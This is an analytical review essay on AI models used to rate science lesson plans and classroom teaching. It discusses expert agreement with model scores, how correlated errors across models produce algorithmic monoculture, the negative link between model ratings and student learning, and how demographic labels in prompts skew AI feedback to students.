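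An official review of the sculpture unit found few weaknesses. In the *EQuIP Rubric for Science Evaluation* (2024), reviewers from the National Science Teaching Association rated the unit on 19 criteria, giving 16 the highest rating, "Extensive", and the other three "Adequate". Eight of the nine criteria that He and colleagues used correspond directly to official ones, and all eight were rated Extensive. The ninth, feedback, has two near equivalents, one rated Extensive and the other Adequate. The other two Adequate ratings were for guidance on scoring students' work and the gradual withdrawal of support, neither of which was among the nine criteria.

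The same leniency explains most of the agreement between the models. Gemini and GPT-4o gave identical scores in 88 of 108 cases, but two independent raters who gave each score as often as these models did would match by chance in about 84, assuming that all the models' lower scores were 2s.

Claude's 37.0% is just as hard to interpret, because a strict rater that can recognise good lessons and a rater that is harsh about everything would both do badly on a set with no weak lessons. Li and colleagues' benchmark also has too few weak lessons, though the shortage is less severe. Researchers could deliberately damage some of the good units by moving the explanation ahead of the experiment, inserting a factual error or deleting the assessment, then check whether the model lowers only the relevant score.

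### Reviewing with the answer in view

The experts also saw each model's answer before giving their own opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects people's judgements. They had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations with themes from a fixed list, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others worked unaided.

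Workers who saw the model's suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues then tested the model against these labels, which its own suggestions had influenced, its measured performance also rose significantly.

Experts in science education probably have firmer views of their own than online workers judging unfamiliar themes. They were also willing to contradict a model, since they rejected nearly two-thirds of Claude's scores. But the question they answered made it easy to agree, because an expert who would have given a lesson a 2 might still find a 3 defensible, particularly with a paragraph of evidence beside it. The 69.6% is therefore probably higher than the share of cases in which the experts would have chosen the model's score on their own.

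The standard EQuIP procedure avoids this problem. NextGenScience's *EQuIP Rubric for Lessons & Units* (2016) tells reviewers to record their evidence and ratings individually before they discuss them as a team. He and colleagues could similarly have collected the experts' scores before showing them the models' answers. This would have given a fair measure of agreement and shown how far the models' answers changed the experts' minds.

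### How often the experts agreed with each other

He and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa between the two experts of about 0.29 for physical science, 0.47 for life science and 0.49 for earth science. They suggest that physical science lessons may be more subjective to judge, or that the rubric is harder to apply to them.

These kappas are lower than hoped. They come from experts marking "agree" or "disagree" on AI outputs, so they measure how consistently the experts accepted the same outputs, not how closely two experts would agree if each rated the lessons from scratch.

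Some of the agreement also arose because both experts mostly accepted two of the models' scores and mostly rejected the third's. Suppose each expert had ignored the lessons and independently accepted scores at random, at rates of 84.3% for GPT-4o, 37.0% for Claude and 87.1% for Gemini. They would have agreed 68.1% of the time. Chance agreement, calculated in the usual way from the overall acceptance rate, is 57.6%, so their kappa would be 0.25. If the published kappas refer to the scores, the experts' agreement on physical science was barely higher than this.

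The difference between subjects is also small. Together, the kappas and acceptance rates imply that the experts gave the same mark to about 71% of the scores in physical science, 77% in earth science and 78% in life science. The gap is six or seven of the 108 scores per subject, and each subject is represented by only a handful of units, so this is weak evidence for a claim about physical science in general.

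### The balancing sculpture

He and colleagues had planned to sort the experts' comments into themes and compare them by model and criterion, but they published two worked cases instead. The first is the sculpture lesson, from an OpenSciEd third-grade unit on forces, in which students use everyday classroom materials to find out what makes a sculpture stable.

Rater A gave the lesson a 3 because it "encourages iterative sense-making", with students predicting, testing and revising. Rater B gave it a 1, arguing that the lesson never explicitly prompts students to use core ideas such as force or balance, and that a class could treat it as "more of an arts-and-crafts exercise than a science investigation". It is unclear where these two scores came from, because the experts were only asked to agree or disagree with the models' scores.

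He and colleagues see a deep divide here between people who value learning that emerges from building things and people who want the science made explicit. The official review describes what the lesson contains, which allows a closer look.

Rater B is right about force. According to the unit's planning document, students "will not label these as forces yet". The teacher introduces the word in the next lesson, when the class returns to its earlier ideas and adds arrows to show pushes and pulls. Rater B's complaint about balance is harder to defend. Students build a sculpture twice, measure how far the objects are from the centre and record which designs stay up, while the teacher asks what they did to cause the sculpture to balance. NSTA's reviewers cited this activity as evidence that the unit integrates practices, core ideas and concepts. However, they criticised the lesson because students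 read a book about symmetry but are not then prompted to use the idea to explain anything.

Much of the difference between 3 and 1 may therefore depend on whether the reviewer judges the lesson alone or as the second step in a unit of 14. The lesson is a building activity that never mentions forces, but it supplies the observations that students explain in the next lesson. NextGenScience provides 12 criteria for a lesson and 19 for a unit, and the extra ones include whether the lessons build on each other. He and colleagues applied nine of the lesson criteria to materials they call sometimes units and sometimes lessons. A rule on how to treat ideas that a later lesson completes might have brought the two experts much closer, whatever their philosophies of teaching.

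### The insulated cup

The models gave different scores in the second case, a lesson in which students design a cup that keeps water warm, test it and use temperature data to improve it. Claude gave it a 1 because the lesson did not explicitly require students to explain why their design worked. GPT-4o gave it a 2 and praised "a real-world application of engineering practices" without pointing to anything specific. Gemini gave it a 3, quoted the lesson and stressed that students analyse real data and revise their models.

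He and colleagues describe three "AI epistemologies", or views of what counts as knowledge: Claude's strict and prescriptive, GPT-4o's neutral and shallow, and Gemini's holistic. One lesson is limited evidence for such broad claims. The models seem to have rated each criterion only once, and a second run might have given different scores. Claude's severity and Gemini's generosity are well established across 108 ratings. But a rater that gives nearly everything a 3 would have given this lesson a 3 whatever its theory of learning, so that score is not evidence of a particular epistemology.

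Claude's objection can also be partly checked against the teacher's guide, which would quickly show whether the lesson tells students to explain why their design worked. He and colleagues do not report what the guide contains or which score the experts accepted. The lesson is also hard to look up. They label it Unit L4.1 for fifth grade, but OpenSciEd's Unit 4.1 in NSTA's *Grade 4* catalogue is about collisions. The nearest match is the sixth-grade unit in OpenSciEd's *6th Grade Science Thermal Energy*, which begins by comparing two cups for cold drinks.

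### Showing several rationales

From these cases, He and colleagues conclude that designers should not aim for consensus alone. They propose systems that show a teacher several rationales for the same lesson and let the teacher switch between them, perhaps through AI "personas" that represent different teaching philosophies. They are building a system of this kind that uses several AI agents to develop curriculum.

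The proposal would also change how developers train an AI rater. Each lesson in the training data usually has one correct score. If Rater A gives a 3 and Rater B a 1, a developer might record the average, 2, which trains the model towards a score and a rationale that neither expert gave. He and colleagues instead suggest "disagreement-aware" loss functions. A loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For the sculpture lesson, such a function could reward the model for giving 1 and 3 equal probability. The software could then show the teacher both views or warn that reviewers are split.

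Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, describe a tutor's hint that one experienced educator might label effective support and another might label giving away the answer. Both readings are defensible, and a dataset with a single label loses one of them. They criticise studies that have raters discuss their labels until they reach a target kappa and then report only the kappa. High agreement can also rest on a shared mistake. If all the raters define engagement as raising a hand, they will agree almost perfectly and miss every student who is engaged but quiet. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) similarly argues that human ratings are subjective, biased and often inconsistent, so researchers should examine them before using them to test a model.

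Two conflicting rationales are useful to a teacher because they show what a score depends on. A teacher who reads that the sculpture lesson is strong on testing and revising but never mentions forces can decide whether the omission matters for their class, which they could not do from a score of 2 alone.

The first objection is that teachers turn to AI largely to save time, and nine criteria with three rationales each come to 27 paragraphs per lesson. He et al. have not tested whether teachers who see several rationales make better decisions than teachers who see one.

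A more serious worry is that showing alternatives makes them all look equally credible. If one rationale rests on an invented quotation, presenting it as a different perspective gives it undeserved authority. People who can switch between raters can also choose the answer they prefer. A publisher with access to all three models could quote Gemini's rating of 3 for nearly any unit it sells.

It is also doubtful whether three commercial models can represent three schools of thought about teaching. In this study, the models differed most clearly in how high they scored. A supplier can change that with an update, and the models may share errors that comparing them would not reveal. A developer who wants to show both the explicit and the exploratory view of science teaching would be safer writing two rubrics with people who hold those views and having the same model apply each one.

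### When a disagreement is an error

Some human disagreement should be treated as noise, though He and colleagues write otherwise. It is hard to tell which disagreements are noise. Thomas and colleagues usefully distinguish judgements that need little inference from judgements that need a lot. A tutor either used the student's name or did not, so if two raters differ, one is wrong. Whether a ten-second pause was deep thought or distraction depends on context and interpretation, so careful raters may continue to differ.

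Two reviewers may disagree about whether a unit has an assessment at the end, whether a quoted sentence appears on the page given, or whether a diagram of forces is correct. They should settle these questions by checking the unit, because keeping both answers as "perspectives" would preserve a mistake. They may also disagree because they read a criterion differently, as with the sculpture lesson, and then whoever maintains the rubric should write a rule. Teachers benefit from seeing the disagreements that remain after those checks, such as how much weight to give open exploration against explicit vocabulary.

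Thomas and colleagues add a case in which raters hardly disagree. Two raters watching classroom video may notice the same event but mark it as starting a few seconds apart. In one study, raw agreement often exceeded 90% while kappa stayed low, because the calculation counted small timing differences as disagreements. Lesson reviews can also show apparent conflict because of how researchers divide up the material, if one reviewer rates a lesson and another rates the unit around it.

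Training also removes some disagreement. NextGenScience warns that reviewers rarely become proficient with the rubric without at least two days of good professional learning. When two raters agree more often after a discussion, they may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or one of them may have given in. Thomas and colleagues recommend that researchers report who the raters were, how the definitions changed and how they resolved conflicts, so readers can judge which happened.

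Official reviewers discuss their disagreements. According to NSTA, three experienced reviewers rate a unit separately on all 19 criteria, then meet and debate the evidence until they agree on a rating. NextGenScience considers discussion essential but complete consensus unnecessary. The published NSTA report gives one rating per criterion but also prints evidence against that rating in purple, even for criteria rated Extensive. This is why a review with a perfect total of 9 includes the remark about the symmetry book.

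An AI rater could use the same format, giving one score and the best evidence on each side. Teachers would have far less to read than with three full rationales, and they could check every item against the lesson. The format would not help with a real conflict of values, where a single score still has to favour one side, but it seems the better default for most criteria in most lessons.

### What teachers look for in materials

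Science education experts are only one group with views on quality. For *The evolving definition of quality*, Garay Abad and Hattie surveyed 2,102 teachers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in late 2024. On a scale of 1 to 5, the teachers rated 26 statements about materials and one about how their own idea of quality had changed. Garay Abad and Hattie compared 1,575 of these teachers in four groups by years of experience.

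| Statement or feature | Under 2 years | 2–5 years | 6–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating and interactive content | 4.29 | 4.16 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| Compliance with curriculum standards | 3.96 | 3.85 | 3.74 | 3.89 |
| Ease of use | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.82 | 3.84 |
| Support for different learning needs | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Inclusion of current research | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.27 | 3.34 |
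| My definition of quality has changed greatly | 3.47 | 3.56 | 3.75 | 3.78 |

Newer teachers cared somewhat more about stimulating content and about what they could learn from colleagues' materials. Experienced teachers put more weight on ease of use, varied learning needs and current research. The groups differed on 13 of the 27 items by more than chance would readily explain.

The differences are small, however. The largest in the table is 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and most are below 0.2. Garay Abad and Hattie report larger effects than their own averages support. For the statement about a changed definition of quality, they give a difference of 0.54 standard deviations between the most experienced teachers and those with two to five years, but the published means and standard deviation give 0.24. Answers also varied widely within each group. Two teachers picked at random would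 typically differ by about a point on ease of use, several times the gap between career stages. Setting a tool's criteria by a teacher's years of service would therefore often produce a poor match, and it would be better to let the teacher choose them.

Ratings differed by a similar amount between subjects. Mathematics teachers rated options for adapting work to different students at 4.24, compared with 4.03 among other teachers. Special education teachers rated compliance with the curriculum lower than others did, at 3.73 compared with 3.90. But teachers at every stage gave high ratings to clear learning goals and clear organisation.

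The sample limits how far these findings generalize, because all the teachers volunteered for the survey and used eduki, an online marketplace where teachers sell and share materials. Garay Abad also works for eduki. The survey compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show that any teacher's priorities changed with experience.

Even so, the answers suggest a gap in the EQuIP rubric. Teachers rated time-saving features at 4.00 on average, but EQuIP has no criterion for time or ease of use, so a unit can earn the highest rating and still require more preparation than a teacher can manage in a week. Eduki's quality rubric, which grew out of this research, includes readiness for the classroom but leaves out alignment with a curriculum, because a teacher in Italy may buy a lesson written in Peru. The purpose of EQuIP is to judge alignment with a particular set of standards,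 so the same lesson could do well on one rubric and poorly on the other even if both reviewers read it correctly.

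## The effects of judging every classroom with similar models

When two reviewers disagree about a lesson, one school may reject it while another teaches it. Schools that all use the same AI rater get the same verdict, so any mistake in it affects them all. Uniform judgement means applying one rater, or several that judge in similar ways, to many different classrooms. Researchers who study hiring and lending call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose everything to one disease.

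### Three schools and one rater

Suppose three schools review the same lessons, and each school's rater misjudges 10% of them. If the raters make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three misjudge a given lesson is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the schools share one rater, the chance is 10%.

| Schools that misjudge the lesson | Three independent raters | One shared rater |
|---|---|---|
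| None | 729 lessons | 900 lessons |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Both columns contain 300 misjudgements, and every school judges 900 lessons correctly either way, so testing accuracy at any one school would show no difference. The shared rater has an advantage in that more lessons get the right verdict at every school. But every school misjudges the other 100, and because the schools never disagree, nothing alerts them to the errors. With independent raters, the schools disagree on 270 lessons, which gives them a reason to check those lessons again.

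Real raters fall between these extremes. For two raters, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate raters always err together. If both error rates are 10%, both raters misjudge the same 1% of lessons when ρ is 0, 3.7% when it is 0.3, and 10% when it is 1.

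### The argument's origin in hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the formal argument against monoculture. In its model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person, so it benefits from an independent ranking.

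Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, two hiring firms can both end up worse off by using the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their human evaluators. Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than if both had kept their own evaluators.

This result does not carry over directly to schools because, unlike firms hiring from the same pool of applicants, schools can choose the same lesson without limiting each other's options.

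*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is the closer parallel, since it looks at the people being judged. It calls it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. It measures monoculture by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. For the three schools with a shared rater, the ratio is 10% / 0.1% = 100.

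Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether models that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail on the same cases. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained sets of prediction models either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests with photographs, classifiers built on a shared foundation model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch. Two products built on the same model may therefore make different mistakes, and finding out whether they do requires testing them.

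### Different companies, similar mistakes

A group of schools may struggle to spread the risk by buying from different suppliers, because sellers rarely name the model behind a product and models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

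Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. The formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The equivalent figure for human annotators on the same sentences was 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right in 90.9% of cases. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached 99.99%.

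Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true or false, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from the p₁p₂ term in the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. A school that wants fewer joint mistakes would therefore do better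 to look for accurate raters first and varied ones second.

### Testing raters against what students learned

None of these tests involved a classroom. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) studied how models judge real teaching. They used transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from an American project that followed roughly 350 teachers in four school districts over three years.

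Sixteen models rated segments of these lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Four came from a rubric for mathematics teaching and covered the teacher's explanations, the handling of student errors, students' questioning and reasoning, and precise mathematical language. The other three were behaviour management, instructional dialogue and positive climate, from the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), a widely used observation rubric. Each model rated every segment with three prompts. One requested only a score, another requested step-by-step reasoning, and the third added details of the rating scale. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video.

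Hardy and Kim compared the models' scores with the experts' ratings and with value-added measures. A value-added measure estimates how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than their earlier results predicted. If students with similar past results usually score 60 on a test and one teacher's students average 64, that teacher's value added is 4 points. Real measures also account for differences between classes. Hardy and Kim combined estimates from a state test and a test given by the project.

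They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order in which two sources put the same lessons:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If experts rank four lessons A, B, C, D and a model ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, B and C, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. The version used for real scores also adjusts for ties. Tau suits a study of whether models can tell better teaching from worse because it depends only on order, so a consistently lenient model can still reach 1.

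### Agreement with each other and not with learning

The models' scores were more similar to one another than to the experts' scores. Each model's scores for different aspects of teaching were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were, so a transcript that scored well for dialogue tended to score well for handling errors. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a general standard of good teaching that doesn't separate the skills experts learn to distinguish. They attribute this to training on similar internet text, which contains almost no real classroom talk because privacy laws protect children. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different text.

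The models' scores were often negatively related to learning. The models that agreed best with the experts were no better at identifying classes that learned more, and neither were versions built for longer reasoning. After Hardy and Kim adjusted the value-added measures for other influences, such as the district and the make-up of the class, the average relationship was negative for all seven aspects, with an overall tau of −0.156. Ignoring ties, the models put about 42 of every 100 pairs of lessons in the same order as learning and 58 in the opposite order.

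| Aspect of teaching | Experts' ratings and learning (τ) | Models' ratings and learning, adjusted (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | 0.07 | −0.356 |
| Handling of student errors | 0.02 | −0.233 |
| Teacher explanations | not tested | −0.212 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | −0.181 |
| Positive climate | not tested | −0.141 |
| Instructional dialogue | 0.02 | −0.139 |
| Student questioning and reasoning | not tested | −0.124 |

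The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the experts' figures use the unadjusted measures. The adjustment is also debatable because it removes the effect of teachers' own mathematical knowledge, which is one way good teachers help students learn. The right-hand column therefore describes the relationship with only part of a teacher's effect. However, the simpler analysis also found many negative relationships.

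Combining models made their ratings more negatively correlated with learning. One method weighted each model's vote by its score on a test of teaching knowledge, and the other kept only the cases in which three models gave the same rating. For the handling of student errors, the weighted vote moved the typical tau with learning from about −0.15 to −0.28. For behaviour management, keeping only unanimous ratings pushed it below −0.2. Averaging cancels models' separate errors but not their shared ones, so if the models share a wrong judgement, combining them reproduces it more consistently than any one model does.

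### How much a better model or prompt could fix

To find out what a school or developer could do about the mismatch, Hardy and Kim took the squared difference between each model score and the value-added measure. They then estimated how much of the variation in this error came from the aspect of teaching, the transcript, the model, the prompt and their combinations. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for about 15%. Combinations that involved particular transcripts accounted for larger shares. For example, 19% depended on which model was rating which aspect of which transcript. Switching models would therefore bring the scores of some lessons closer to the value-added measure and move others further from it, and it would be hard to predict which.

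In a second analysis, which covered all seven aspects and tracked whether scores were too high or too low, up to 56.4% of the variation involved the model or prompt in some way. The 15% therefore does not mean that the models share the remaining 85% of the error. The rest of the variation, a little under half, arose whatever the model or prompt, so no choice of either can remove it.

### Limits of the classroom evidence

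In Hardy and Kim's study, the experts watched the lessons, but the models had only transcripts, so they could not hear a teacher's tone or see that a class had stopped listening. Models may do better on unit plans, which are written documents. Hardy and Kim's results are good evidence that models can agree with one another and still be wrong about a classroom, but weak evidence about how often they are wrong about a unit plan.

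Value-added measures are also noisy. According to Hardy and Kim, they are about as accurate as forecasting a baseball pitcher's results from one season to the next. They cover a whole year of teaching, while each rating covers a few minutes. Even the experts' ratings were barely related to value-added measures. Random noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero and would not by itself make it negative across all seven aspects. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that some unmeasured feature of the sample could.

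Other rating methods also produce negative results. *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025) compared human and automated ratings of classroom talk with students' test scores, interest and confidence in mathematics, and found that both were only weakly related to these outcomes. The automated scores for two aspects of talk were negatively related to students' interest, and an earlier German study had found the same for human ratings of teaching. Learning is the outcome that matters most, but both human and automated ratings of a few minutes of teaching predict it poorly.

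The data cover only American mathematics lessons in two grades. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and current models could do better.

### What several models side by side can show

These findings weaken the proposal to show teachers several models' rationales for the same lesson. A teacher who reads three matching rationales will probably trust the verdict more, but the three may be little more than one opinion. A tool should not present the number of models that agree as a measure of confidence.

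Disagreement between similar models is still useful. If two models each misjudge 10% of lessons and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong about 3.7% of lessons. The second model therefore gives a different verdict on about 63% of the lessons that the first gets wrong. A teacher with little time could mainly check the criteria on which the models differ, and occasionally one on which they agree.

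Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared mistakes without an expert. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share a mistake. A school could ask in separate prompts whether a unit requires students to explain their results and whether it omits this requirement. After correction for a tendency to answer yes, the method caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

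### Lessons that do not fit the standard

Shared mistakes matter most if they always affect the same kind of lesson. In a unit for a fishing village, for example, students might interview older relatives about the tides, in their own language, before they see a diagram. A model rating this unit may misread a language that was rare in its training text, or look for scientific terms that appear only later. The sculpture lesson that divided He and colleagues' two experts also left the word "force" for the following lesson. Open inquiry has a similar problem, because when students decide what to investigate, the plan contains less for a model to quote as evidence.

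A direct test would check whether the rater gives equal scores to equally good lessons that differ only in their local content or openness. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

*I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the American CLASS rubric to kindergartens in Hong Kong. GPT-5 scored 71 transcripts, mostly in Chinese, after seeing 16 others with scores and notes from trained local raters. Its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.41 for emotional support, 0.12 for classroom organisation and 0.20 for instructional support. On a seven-point scale, it scored lower than the raters on positive climate (4.28 against 5.44) and regard for children's perspectives (3.69 against 4.39), but higher on concept development (2.83 against 2.43).

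Fong and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.681, which looks much better than the correlations, probably because it covers all ten aspects together. The model and the raters both gave nearly every class high marks for a lack of negativity and low marks for concept development, so a program that gave every class the same typical score for each aspect would also agree well with the raters. The correlations show how well the model distinguished one class from another, which it did poorly except on emotional support.

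A teacher in Hong Kong would have reason to object to these scores, but the study can't show that culture is the cause. The model had no video, and people convey warmth partly through their faces and tone. Fong and colleagues point out that the raters may also have been too generous.

Models also make the same mistakes about local knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A national curriculum, like a legal system, has details that apply only in one country. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) claims more broadly that leading models mainly reflect Western, Anglo-American views and can present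 them as universal.

Evidence from Ghana shows that a model can use local knowledge when asked to, and that a standard written by people in the same country can still fit local classrooms badly. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts compared lesson plans made using ChatGPT with those of the national curriculum body. They found the AI plans more specific to local culture, and one expert praised a plan that let students answer in English or Dagbani, a local language. The official plans covered national priorities such as inclusion more systematically. The experts judged plans that a model had written, so the study doesn't show how a model would rate local lessons.

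Sometimes the rubric causes the poor fit. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean literature undergraduates scored six student essays and 24 AI essays. The AI essays scored higher on formal features and organisation. The students' essays ranked first or tied for first on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, the qualities on which the readers agreed least. The sample is tiny, and the readers knew which essays were AI-written. Still, the study illustrates how a rubric can undervalue distinctive work, since rubric writers prefer criteria on which raters agree and such work may excel on the others. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) found a similar pattern in lesson designs. A model using standard rubrics scored the designs nearly equally, with the largest gap under 7% of the scale, while expert teachers described clear differences in creativity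 and usefulness.

A rubric can also include local fit as a criterion. The tool in *LLMs to Support K-12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (2025) scores a lesson against a rubric, gives the teacher feedback and suggests ways to adapt the lesson to their students' backgrounds. It distinguishes token references to a culture from substantive changes. This would help with lessons that a general rubric undervalues, if someone who knows the community checks the scores.

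### The case for a common standard

The alternative to a shared rater is usually human judgement, but observers get tired, their scores drift, and keeping them consistent takes repeated training. Human mistakes are also correlated, so three schools with human reviewers would all misjudge the same lesson more than 0.1% of the time, the rate expected if their errors were independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of hiring managers who overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent. Raghavan helped to write the original argument against monoculture, but this later paper concludes that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose.

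A common standard could most help students whose schools have no good reviewers. Suppose one school's experts misjudge 5% of lessons, while another school has no trained reviewers and misjudges 30%. A shared rater with a 10% error rate would cut the second school's mistakes by two-thirds but double the first school's. Hardy and Kim are critical of AI raters, but they point out that much of the popular teaching material online is poor, and that the people who most need advice are the least able to judge its quality. It would be sensible for the first school to keep its experts and the second to use the rater.

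But local reviewers also know things that outsiders don't. Hardy and Kim cite research by Ho and Kane in which school administrators rated teaching more reliably than fellow teachers did. Administrators from the teacher's own school were 18% more reliable than those from elsewhere. Some of that consistency could come from opinions they already held about the teacher, so it does not prove they were more accurate.

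Hedden and Raghavan's best-known reply to the concern about exclusion is that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The reply about exclusion fails for lessons because the number of good ratings isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance of being hired with many different algorithms than with one. A rubric with a pass mark works the same way. If schools used different raters, both good but unusual units and bad units would be more likely to be accepted somewhere.

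They also argue that one system could pool the judgements of many systems and do at least as well as those systems used separately. In their simulations of hiring, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates chose the best candidates. The simulations assume independent errors, but evidence on panels of models shows that the models' errors are far from independent. The pooled system would need sources that differ more than today's models do, such as teachers' reviews or results from classrooms that have tried the unit.

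If schools share a single rater, publishers could also learn which phrases raise its scores and add them without improving the lessons. Hedden and Raghavan note that gaming is possible even when firms use different algorithms, since a job candidate can concentrate on one of them. A publisher that wants to sell to every school has less reason to concentrate on one rater among several, so in education a shared rater probably increases the temptation to game the scores.

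The strongest argument for judging classrooms with similar models is that mistakes are easier to find and correct when they all come from one system. If three schools share a rater, one careful audit serves all three, and a correction reaches all of them at once. But the audit has to include unusual lessons. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lessons use a local language, and the rater misjudges 12 of them and 88 of the other 980. Its overall error rate is 10%, but it is wrong about 60% of the local-language lessons. A random sample of 100 lessons would contain only about two of those 20, so auditors would have to seek out such lessons and ask reviewers who know the language to read them.

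## Differences in AI scores and feedback between groups of students

An AI rater that misjudges lessons in a local language may also misjudge the students who speak it. A model may treat students unequally when a teacher or a school's software labels them in the prompt, for example as an "English learner". Even without such a label, it may respond to features of the writing that are more common in one group than in another, such as missing articles or slang. These features remain in an essay even if the school stops sending labels.

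### Labels in the prompt

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how labels describing a student affect AI feedback. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B commented on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders in the role of a middle school English teacher. Half of the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. The researchers kept each essay the same and added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." They compared the resulting feedback with feedback from a prompt that had no such sentence or one with a contrasting label, such as "motivated" or "White".

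For each label, they found the 20 words that most clearly distinguished its feedback from the comparison feedback, keeping only words that did so in more than one model. They then measured what share of the feedback these words made up, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Words used more | Words used less | Share without label | Share with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
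| English language learner | spelling, vocabulary, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | great, let's, easier, simpler | specific, reasoning, analysis | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | evidence, claim, counterargument | 1.7% | 3.7% |
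| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, data | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Low achievement | correct, error, unclear, vague | compelling, potential, depth | 10.6% | 13.0% |

Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Students labelled as English learners got grammar corrections and fewer comments on their ideas. GPT-4o advised one student labelled "Asian" to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students labelled as low-achieving, however, got brief and disapproving feedback.

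The shares in the table need some care because Tan and colleagues chose words that were distinctive in this feedback and then measured them in the same feedback, so some increase was bound to appear. Word counts are also an indirect measure of substance, and counting how many comments on each essay addressed its argument would have given stronger evidence. The prompt also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which encourages a model to use the description of the student that follows. But a teacher who types a label into a chatbot probably wants the model to use it, so the set-up is realistic. All four models are now old, and the newest ones may or may not behave the same way.

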